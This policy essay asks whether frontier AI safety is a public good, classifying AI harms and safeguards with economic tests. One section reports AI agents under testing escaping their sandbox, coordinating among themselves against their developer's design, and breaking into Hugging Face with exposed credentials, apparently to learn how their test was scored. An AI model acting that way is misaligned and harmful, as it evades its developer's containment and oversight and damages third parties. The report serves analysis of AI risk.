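# Frontier AI safety as a public good and the case for state provision

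## Public goods and the argument for state provision

In economics, a public good is one that many people can enjoy at once and that nobody can withhold from those who do not pay. Street lighting and clean outdoor air are common examples, and national defence is the textbook one, though some writers doubt that it qualifies. Private markets tend to supply too little of such goods, and economists since Adam Smith have taken this as a reason for the state to step in. Over the past decade, some researchers have classed safety from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a public good. If they are right, the same argument supports a state role in AI safety. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "safety" means, and the literature often defines it loosely.

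### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Rice is rival, since a grain that one person eats is gone for everyone else, while a symphony is non-rival. Paul Samuelson built his 1954 theory of public spending on non-rival goods. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep non-payers out at reasonable cost. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains, economists now usually reserve the term "public good" for goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable.

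Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the two-part version of this definition to Musgrave in 1969 and the four-way table found in textbooks to a 1973 book by Musgrave and Musgrave. Samuelson tends to get the credit for the definition.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
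| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

Technology and law can change whether a good is excludable. Radio broadcasts were once non-excludable because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology made it possible to exclude listeners. A car is excludable partly because the police and the courts act against car thieves. A school can easily turn children away, but where a statute forbids it to do so, schooling becomes non-excludable. A good that is non-excludable only because of law or policy is called a publicised good.

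Public goods also differ in reach. A fire service in Lower Manhattan does not benefit Californians, whereas a stable climate is a global public good because it benefits people in all or most countries. Everyone within a public good's reach receives the same amount of it. A resident who wants a smaller army gets the same defence as a neighbour who wants a larger one, and neither can opt out.

The definition of a public good does not depend on who supplies it. Governments often sell electricity, but it is still a private good because a utility can meter it and cut it off. Private individuals sometimes supply public goods. Neighbours clean up a park, and shipowners long paid for British lighthouses through dues collected at ports. Calling something a public good describes how its benefits spread, so showing that the government should supply it requires a further argument.

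### Free riders and the efficient amount

The argument for state provision usually starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside the activity that causes them. Factory smoke is the standard harmful example. A public good always has beneficial externalities, since it reaches people who did not help pay for it, but many externalities involve no public good. For example, a beekeeper's bees may pollinate the orchard next door without benefiting the rest of the village.

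A public bad is a harm or risk that falls on everyone in a group and that no member can reasonably escape, such as smog over a city. Reducing a public bad is a public good, because everyone exposed to the harm benefits. Most claims that AI safety is a public good rely on this reasoning.

A free rider is someone who enjoys a good without contributing to its cost. Writers on public finance before Musgrave knew of such people, and one dismissed them as a "pathological group". According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Musgrave asked in a 1939 footnote what would happen if everybody behaved that way. He answered that each contributor could pay less without visibly affecting the service, but that the service would shrink as more of them did so. James Buchanan introduced the term "free rider" to public finance in 1964.

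How much of a public good should a group have? With a private good, each buyer goes on buying until one more unit is worth only its price to that buyer. One unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so the benefits add up. Samuelson's condition says that the efficient amount, *G*, is the one at which

MB₁(*G*) + MB₂(*G*) + … + MBₙ(*G*) = MC(*G*)

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, the most that person would pay for a little more of the good. The sum includes all *n* members of the group, and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of producing that little more.

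Suppose 100 households live in a valley where the river floods, and each metre of height on a flood wall costs $6,000.

| Metre of wall | Worth to one household | Worth to all 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Second | $80 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Third | $60 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Fourth | $40 | $4,000 | $6,000 |

The third metre's combined benefit to all the households equals its cost, so three metres is the efficient height. A wall of that height costs $18,000 and is worth $24,000 to the valley's households. Yet no household would build even the first metre alone, because it would pay $6,000 for something worth $100 to it.

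Voluntary contributions do not solve the problem. An equal share of the full wall is $180. If 99 households pay, the hundredth can keep its $180 and the wall will be three centimetres lower, a loss it values at $1.80. Every household can make the same calculation. If they all keep their money, there is no wall, and each is $60 worse off than if everybody had paid.

The free-rider theory is right that people contribute too little to public goods, but it tends to overstate the shortfall because real people are less calculating than it assumes. In laboratory games, players choose how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter then doubles and shares out equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that total contributions are typically 40 to 60 per cent of what would be best for the group. Contributions fall as the game repeats and rise when players talk face to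 face.

### Protection, safeguards and the role of the state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's risks may remain after better models replace it at the frontier.

"AI safety" can refer to an end or to the means of reaching it. The end is protection from severe harm, which a population has when it faces a low risk of large-scale harm from frontier AI. The means are safeguards, which include anything that helps produce that protection, such as a safer model, research, testing, monitoring, defence or restraint. In a valley that floods, for example, dry houses are the end. A flood wall and a sandbag are both means, but a sandbag used at one door cannot be used at another at the same time.

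*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (March 2025), similarly distinguishes a core public good from the tools for supplying it. It notes that computing power, research funding and specialist staff are rival and excludable, even if the safety they help to produce is neither. Showing that AI safety is a public good therefore does not establish that any particular safeguard is one.

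State provision means that the state ensures a good is supplied, through rules, payment or its own work. State production is narrower, and means that the state makes the good itself, with its own staff and equipment. The valley's council could order riverside landowners to build the wall, pay a contractor, or send its own engineers. All three are provision, but only the last is production. Someone can therefore want the state to provide AI safety without wanting it to run an AI laboratory.

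### How the claim took shape

An early version of this argument appears in an essay by AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the likely course of AI. The essay describes "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligent AI that benefits humanity, as a global public good, and adds that governments generally supply public goods. It raises the concern that no world government exists to supply global ones, and uses a scheme from Scott Barrett's work on global public goods to examine where cooperation between countries would be hardest. But it defines a public good, roughly, as a desirable good that private companies are likely to undersupply. Calling safety a public good under this definition assumes that the market is likely to undersupply it, which is what the argument needs to show.

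Later work applied the two proper tests of a public good, rivalry and excludability. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) summarised a review he wrote with Seth Baum and used these tests to sort the cooperation problems that AI raises. De Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities as remedies, and found none of them adequate to the whole range of problems.

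Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) applied the tests to safety itself in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. Their main proposal is a public trust that would license training data to the companies that build AI models, but in a short passage on the trust's other uses they call the safety of AI systems a public good. They consider a system safe if people can steer it and it inhibits clear misuse. They argue that safety is non-excludable because people don't have to pay to benefit from a system's safe operation, and non-rival because any number of people can benefit.

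They then turn to data that makes models safer, such as records of which answers people prefer. They argue that developers have reason to let others pay to collect it, so the trust should support its collection and make it public. This argument treats the data as a public good because the safety it serves is one. But a developer can keep its own safety data private, so the data is excludable until someone publishes it, whether or not the safety is.

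The phrase reached a wider audience through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first meeting's statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls AI safety "a global public good" and asks for public and private investment in it. The Chinese text uses the plainer phrase "common interest" of the world, which is not the economists' term.

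A meeting in Venice the following September produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which warns that loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It argues that the "global nature of these risks" makes it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good. But a risk can be global without its remedy being a public good. Hunger is a risk on every continent, and food is a private good. Blomquist and colleagues say the Venice statement treats safety protocols as non-rival and non-excludable, but it mentions neither property.

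The statement is more precise about what states should do, and its requests cover every route to state provision:

- **Rules:** states should require developers to test their models regularly and to undergo independent audits.
- **Payment:** states, along with philanthropists and companies, should support funds for independent safety research. IDAIS wants these to reach "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development; the version that Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed sets the target at a third.
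- **The state's own work:** governments should give their AI safety institutes enough resources for testing, research and standards.

Blomquist and colleagues give the fullest account of frontier AI safety as a public good. They argue that companies may underinvest in safety because they bear its costs but cannot capture all of its benefits, and that governments may likewise wait for one another to act. They recommend no particular policy, and they warn that calling safety a public good could spread responsibility so widely that the leading developers and states feel less responsible.

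The claim that AI safety is a public good differs from the claim that AI itself is one. The Manhattan Declaration of September 2024, which Bengio co-sponsored, was meant to foster AI as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. Today's frontier models don't fit that description well. Developers charge for access to them, which makes them closer to club goods, and Blomquist and colleagues note that American restrictions on technology transfer in January 2025 could shut out whole countries. The Declaration makes more sense as a statement of an aim, that everyone should share in what AI can do.

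A company can sell access to a model while the model's risks fall on people who never bought it, so the case for AI safety does not depend on the goal of widening access. The two goals may even conflict, since sharing capable models more widely can spread dangerous capabilities.

### The argument in steps

None of these works makes the full argument from the nature of the good to a duty of the state, but their claims can be combined into the following one.

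1. **Protection from severe harm by frontier AI is non-rival and non-excludable.** This concerns the end. Individual safeguards may fail either test.
2. **Private actors therefore supply too little of it.** The "therefore" assumes that developers and others act mainly on their own costs and benefits, and that sales, reputation or shared norms do not close the gap.
3. **The state can do better at acceptable cost.** Samuelson's condition gives the state a target, but to find it the state would have to know what people would give for a lower risk of catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have reason to understate such values if their taxes depend on the answer.
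4. **So the state may, or must, provide it.** "May" means that provision is permissible. "Must" means that the state fails in a duty if it does not act, and that conclusion needs a moral or legal premise which the economics does not supply.

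## Which AI harms fall on everyone

Protection from severe harm is only as public as the harm itself. A flood wall serves a whole valley because a flood would reach all of it, while a burglar alarm serves one house because a burglar robs one house at a time. Frontier AI poses harms of both kinds, and the case for calling AI safety a public good rests on those that, like a flood, would reach everyone.

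### Two tests for a harm

The tests for public goods apply to harms with little change. A harm is non-rival if one victim's suffering leaves no less of it for others. Smog is non-rival because one person breathing it doesn't clear the air for anyone else, whereas a lorry-load of rubbish dumped in one garden can't also be in the garden next door. A harm is non-excludable if nobody can buy protection from it at reasonable cost. Both tests apply to a single event, such as one outbreak or one theft. A thousand thefts in a city are a serious problem, but they don't add up to a non-rival harm because each has its own victim.

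Severe loss of control over AI systems passes both tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. If such systems disrupted power and food supplies around the world, hardship in one country would not reduce it in another, and no company could sell protection from it. A milder case, such as a program that nobody can remove from one firm's servers, would be closer to an ordinary computer break-in.

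An engineered pandemic easily passes the first test, since every infection makes others more likely. It passes the second less clearly, because people can buy masks and a few can retreat to a remote house. But a new pathogen can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and most people cannot afford months of isolation.

A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Google AI agent that found a critical flaw in a database engine used in many real-world systems. An attacker who knew about the flaw could have used it to break into many of those systems, and attacking one would have left the others still vulnerable. Organisations can pay for backups and monitoring, but their customers mostly cannot. Someone who has never heard of the program may still depend on a bank or hospital that runs it.

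The loss from an attack on one company falls mainly on the firm and its customers. The firm can pay for better security, though no security is perfect.

The harm from fraud is even more private. Scammers have used cloned voices to persuade executives to transfer millions and to convince ordinary people that a relative needs money. Careful listening is a poor defence. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Calling back on a known number works better and costs almost nothing. If fraud became so common that nobody could trust a telephone call, the loss of trust would be a public bad, but one separate from the theft.

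The two tests give different results for intimate imagery made without consent. Each set of images harms an identifiable person, so the harm is private in the economist's sense, but that person could buy little to prevent it. The tools work from photographs, and many are free or cheap and need no skill. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had made such images of them.

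| Harm | Does one event harm many people at once? | Can people buy protection at reasonable cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of control over AI | Yes | No | Public bad |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Only in part | Public bad |
| Attack on widely used software | Yes, among users and those who depend on them | Only in part | Public bad within a large group |
| Attack on one company | Usually not | In part | Mostly private harm |
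| Fraud | No | Often | Private harm |
| Intimate imagery without consent | No | Hardly at all | Private harm with little private defence |

### The attack on Hugging Face

A real event can be hard to place in one row, as a recent incident shows. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little human direction.

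In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but from 8 July they got past its controls through a flaw in supporting software. They then found login credentials for Hugging Face and other services that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used some of these credentials and further flaws to enter parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service.

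Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records.

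The damage was limited. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it checked its published software and found it clean. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it advised users to change their access tokens. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. They also used an account at another company and a customer's application on a cloud platform as staging posts. They compromised OpenAI's own research systems, but its customers were unaffected.

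Hugging Face had no part in the test, yet it had to investigate the break-in and rebuild the affected machines. Its loss was therefore an externality, but not a public bad, because nearly all the harm outside OpenAI fell on one firm. OpenAI bore some of the harm itself, which gives a developer some reason to take care, though perhaps not enough.

If the agents had altered popular models on the site, the harm could have been less private, spreading to everyone who downloaded them. The break-in would then have belonged in the table's row for widely used software.

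Hugging Face could also do little to prevent the attack at its source. It could repair its own flaws, but it could not see or act on the warning signs at OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that a team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and that in late June on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test run that had set off an alert.

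### Realised harm and exposure

The realised harm of an attack is what its victims suffer, while exposure is the risk that people carry before anyone knows who the victims will be. The two can fall on different groups. For example, a thousand firms may be at risk from an attack that ends up hurting one of them.

Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system under test will escape and break into one of a thousand firms, each equally likely to be the victim. The break-in costs the victim $5 million. Each firm then has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being the victim in a given year, which is an expected loss of $500 a year. Across all thousand firms, the expected loss is $500,000 a year.

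If the developer could remove the danger by spending $200,000 a year on better containment, the spending would be worthwhile. But a firm that cares only about its own expected loss would pay at most $500 towards it. Like the flood wall, containment lowers the risk for all the firms at once, and the developer cannot limit this benefit to some of them. By contrast, stronger security on one firm's own systems protects only that firm and may send the intruder elsewhere.

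The incident did not endanger everyone equally. The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their test, so an unrelated business such as a bakery was never in the same danger. Similar systems could endanger more organisations in future. OpenAI advises organisations across industries to prepare for persistent, coordinated attacks that use AI. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world, and predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own lapse as everyone's problem, but there is no obvious reason why only its models would develop such abilities.

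This reasoning is too broad. The arithmetic stays the same if burglars replace AI systems and households replace firms, so if shared exposure were enough to make a risk public, almost every crime would qualify.

Burglary differs from a pandemic in degree. Locks work fairly well against burglars, and burglaries happen to a few households at a time, so insurers can spread the losses. In the example, each firm could pay an insurer a little over $500 a year and receive $5 million if it became the victim. Insurance doesn't prevent the break-in, but it keeps the loss from ruining anyone. It works much less well when everyone suffers at once, because too few people are unharmed and able to pay. Exposure to AI risk therefore best supports the public-goods argument where private protection is weak and many people would be harmed at once.

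### Partial protection and unequal exposure

Rich people and large firms can buy some protection from most of the harms in the table. If they could buy enough of it at a reasonable price, those harms would no longer be public for them. The July attack gives some idea of how much protection money can buy in cybersecurity. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools and used others to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. This helped it recover quickly, but its defences had not kept the agents out. Even OpenAI, which has some of the best AI models in the world, did not keep its own agents out of its research systems.

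Hugging Face also could not get some of the protection it needed. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then used a model on its own machines. A smaller firm without the equipment or staff to do that might not have been able to analyse the attack.

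In a pandemic, private protection costs more and reaches fewer people. A family in a remote house still depends on people who have to go to work to supply its food, medicine and electricity. A harm that a few people can escape at great expense remains a public bad for everybody else. The more the rich can escape it, the less willing they may be to pay for protection that others need more.

A harm can fall on everyone even if some people are more exposed to it than others. Owners of houses beside a river would pay more for a flood wall because their houses flood first, but the wall protects the whole valley. Samuelson's condition still applies when people would pay different amounts. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People who never use AI are safe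 from a chatbot's bad advice, but they can still catch a virus engineered with AI.

Exposure to some risks, though, is so uneven that calling them universal would hide who is harmed. AI-generated intimate imagery, for example, overwhelmingly targets women and girls.

### How strong the evidence is

A more awkward objection is that the evidence tends to be weakest for the harms that fall on the most people. People already use AI to commit fraud and make non-consensual intimate imagery. The July attack showed that AI agents can break into a company without a human directing them. But nobody has shown that AI has caused a pandemic or that a developer has permanently lost control of an AI system.

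Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They find robust evidence of cybersecurity vulnerabilities and of harm from AI-generated media, though they lack good data on how common or severe the media harms are. For risks that depend on future AI abilities, researchers rely instead on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They consider these risks uncertain but potentially severe.

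The probability of a harm affects how much protection against it is worth, but not who would suffer from it. People would pay less to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster than a one-in-a-hundred risk of the same disaster. So a harm that would fall on everyone can still justify little spending if it is unlikely enough.

How much AI adds to the risk of biological weapons depends largely on whether it helps people who could not otherwise make them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Answering such questions well does not show that a model can help a beginner do the work in a laboratory. But several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons, so they released them in 2025 with extra safeguards.

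*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that difference in a randomised trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

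The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Chance could easily have produced this difference. The AI group did better on one of the core tasks, growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

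These results count against the claim that any beginner with a 2025 chatbot could make a virus, but they do not show that AI was useless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

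Some parts of the trial were easier than they would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The participants were also beginners, so the results reveal little about how much AI helps trained biologists. The models date from mid-2025. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, which participants received only partway through, and by July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task at which the participants' models often failed. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

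Findings about cyberattacks have become outdated even faster. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, wrote that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Hugging Face reported one in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had given test tasks to the AI agents that carried out the attack, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

Bengio and colleagues also judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The July attack does not overturn that judgement, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. But a developer can be slow to find out, as OpenAI was when it connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion had ended. This is some evidence that the more serious risk deserves attention, but it is not enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

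### Harms that need another ground

Severe loss of control of AI and an engineered pandemic would each harm people widely enough that preventing them counts as a public good. How strongly they support the case for state provision depends on how much AI raises their likelihood, which remains uncertain. Preventing a large attack on shared software is also a public good, at least for the people who rely on it, and there is stronger evidence that AI has the relevant skills.

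Fraud and intimate imagery justify state action on different grounds. Criminal law forbids fraud because it wrongs the victim, whether the voice on the telephone is human or synthetic. Consumer law can add duties for businesses, such as requiring banks to check unusual payments. The case for laws against making and sharing intimate imagery is stronger because victims can do so little to protect themselves, and it would hold even if only one person were at risk.

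An attack on a single company calls for both compensation and better containment at the developer. Liability law can make whoever caused the damage pay for it, provided the victim can identify them. When Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. But compensation comes after the attack and goes only to the firm that suffered the loss. The other firms that might have been attacked share an interest in better containment, so the public-goods argument applies to that part of the problem.

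## Which safeguards benefit people who do not pay

Better containment at an AI developer protects firms that never pay for it. Many other safeguards serve only their buyers, or only one user at a time. An hour of a security expert's work is a private good, for example, while a published research finding is a public good. The table sorts the main safeguards by whether people who do not pay can be excluded and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

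| Safeguard | Does one person's use leave as much for others? | Can the supplier keep non-payers out? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's reliability in its user's own work | Yes | Yes | Club good |
| A model's refusal to help attackers | Yes | No | Public good |
| A developer's restraint | Yes | No | Public good |
| Unpublished research and test results | Yes | Yes | Club good |
| Published research and test results | Yes | No | Public good |
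| Evaluators' time and computing power | No | Yes | Private good |
| Access to a restricted model | Yes, while computing power lasts | Yes | Club good |
| A repaired flaw in free, shared software | Yes | No | Public good |

### Reliability, refusals and restraint

Buyers pay for some kinds of safety. A company that lets an AI agent manage its accounts wants an agent that won't delete them, and it may switch developers to get one. This reliability comes with the model, which the developer can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay.

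A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack protects the attacker's intended victims, most of whom never bought the model. Honest customers may get little from the refusals except inconvenience. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that its extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, so protecting other people can inconvenience customers.

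Some features benefit both customers and people who do not pay. An agent that stays within its instructions is more useful to its owner and less dangerous to everyone else. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put decoy targets into a simulated version of the test the agents had been taking. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. These figures are OpenAI's own, and Astra may behave differently outside the simulation. If customers prefer agents that follow instructions, their purchases pay for some protection that outsiders get free.

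A developer's restraint benefits everyone its model might have harmed. When OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, it could not limit the reduction in risk to its own customers. The developer also loses time and sales by holding back.

### Research, tests and the people who run them

Any number of laboratories can use a safety method at once, but whoever invents it can keep it secret. Publishing it lets competitors benefit too. For example, Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, according to its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, then used both to measure the dangers of its own models. It ran Astra on ExploitBench, and its agents were being tested on ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging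 Face.

Publishing a test can also make it less useful. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built an internal version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. A method for making models safer doesn't become less useful in this way, however many laboratories use it.

Developers can choose to share one tool widely and another narrowly. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with a model that it does not offer to the public. Anthropic and its partners wrote instructions and software that help a model search code and sort what it finds. In May 2026 Anthropic offered these tools on request to the security teams of qualifying customers. Cisco, one of the partners, published the specification for a similar system for anyone to use, which made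 the specification a public good. The tools Anthropic offered are also non-rival, but they did not become a public good because Anthropic limited who could get them.

Competitors have some reason to share safety knowledge. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety although they compete for customers. They identify similar "areas of mutual interest" in AI, including some methods of verification, standards for managing risk, and thresholds at which a risk calls for action. They reason that no company or country gains when AI causes an accident or helps a malicious user. Sharing works best for knowledge that gives its owner little commercial advantage. For example, a developer may be willing to tell its rivals when a model is too dangerous to release, but not how it made its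 own model more dependable.

Test results are as easy to share as any other finding, but producing them takes scarce labour. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic (2026) says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws to the software's maintainers. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, are also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

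Evaluators also need access to the model and its records, which the developer can refuse. METR and Redwood Research could study the July attack from inside OpenAI because the company gave their staff access. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, proposes a network of private organisations that would inspect the largest developers and check their safety claims. An inspector's time would still be a private good that somebody would have to pay for, but everyone could use the findings if the inspectors published them.

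### When safety work also improves the model

Blomquist and colleagues divide the public goods of AI safety into three layers:

- **Technical:** safe and reliable AI systems, along with the tools and procedures for testing them.
- **Knowledge:** scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it.
- **Institutional:** shared rules and practices, such as procedures for responding to an accident.

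Each layer includes some things that spread freely and some that don't. For instance, any laboratory can copy an accident procedure, but few people may have the skill to carry it out. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether knowledge is itself a public good or a tool for producing one. It can be both, since a published finding is non-rival and non-excludable whatever people use it for. The layers help to list what safety requires, but each safeguard still needs the two tests, because safeguards in the same layer can give different results.

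The same paper describes a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety work often needs advanced AI capabilities or helps to produce them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, may help people spot dangerous behaviour but also build more powerful systems. Blomquist and colleagues consider that developers can separate work such as shutdown mechanisms, access controls and accident procedures from improving a model's abilities. They consider it harder to separate work on reliability and on methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

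The boundary is difficult to draw. The paper puts evaluation frameworks on both sides of it, and later includes interpretability tools among the work that can be separated. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how closely the two aims can overlap. Bai and colleagues trained a model partly on feedback from another model. Compared with using human feedback alone, this could improve harmlessness or helpfulness without reducing the other.

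This overlap encourages investment in safety, because a method that also improves the product can earn back its cost. It also discourages sharing, because publishing the method would improve competitors' products too. Governments face a similar choice when sharing a safety technique might strengthen a rival country's military or cyber capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing the main principles, perhaps through a trusted intermediary, while withholding sensitive details. That could work for a warning about a dangerous kind of failure, but less well for a method that is useless without its details.

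### Restricted access to cyber defences

The overlap is especially awkward in cybersecurity, where a model that finds a flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

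Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the programme added about 150 organisations in June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* said that everyone else was "still outside the club". Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but SC Media cited a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

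Governments can also block access. In June the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend access to Mythos 5, the next model in the series, and Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic cut off all its Glasswing partners on 12 June. By August Anthropic was extending access again. In October it moved existing partners into a larger programme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals.

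OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra by task. The widely available version can review code for security flaws and fix them but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders.

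Access of this kind is a club good. The developer can turn applicants away, and one defender's use of the model takes nothing from another's as long as there is enough computing power. Economists usually regard exclusion from a non-rival good as wasteful, because an extra member would benefit while taking almost nothing from the others. Here, however, an extra member might be an attacker or careless enough to let one in. Excluding such people protects everyone, including honest defenders who are also turned away.

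Those defenders still lose something, as Hugging Face did when safety filters blocked its analysis of the July attack. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also reports that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release. A developer may have good reasons to limit access and still choose who gets it based on what suits its business.

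### Why a repaired flaw reaches further

Fixing a software flaw can benefit people who will never be allowed to use the model that found it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anyone can download Firefox for free, and one person's update doesn't leave less for others. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have used the flaw to set up a convincing copy of a bank's website, so the repair protects the bank's customers.

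The maker of paid software could limit a repair to customers with current licences. The repair would then be a club good among the software's direct users, although those users' own customers would still benefit.

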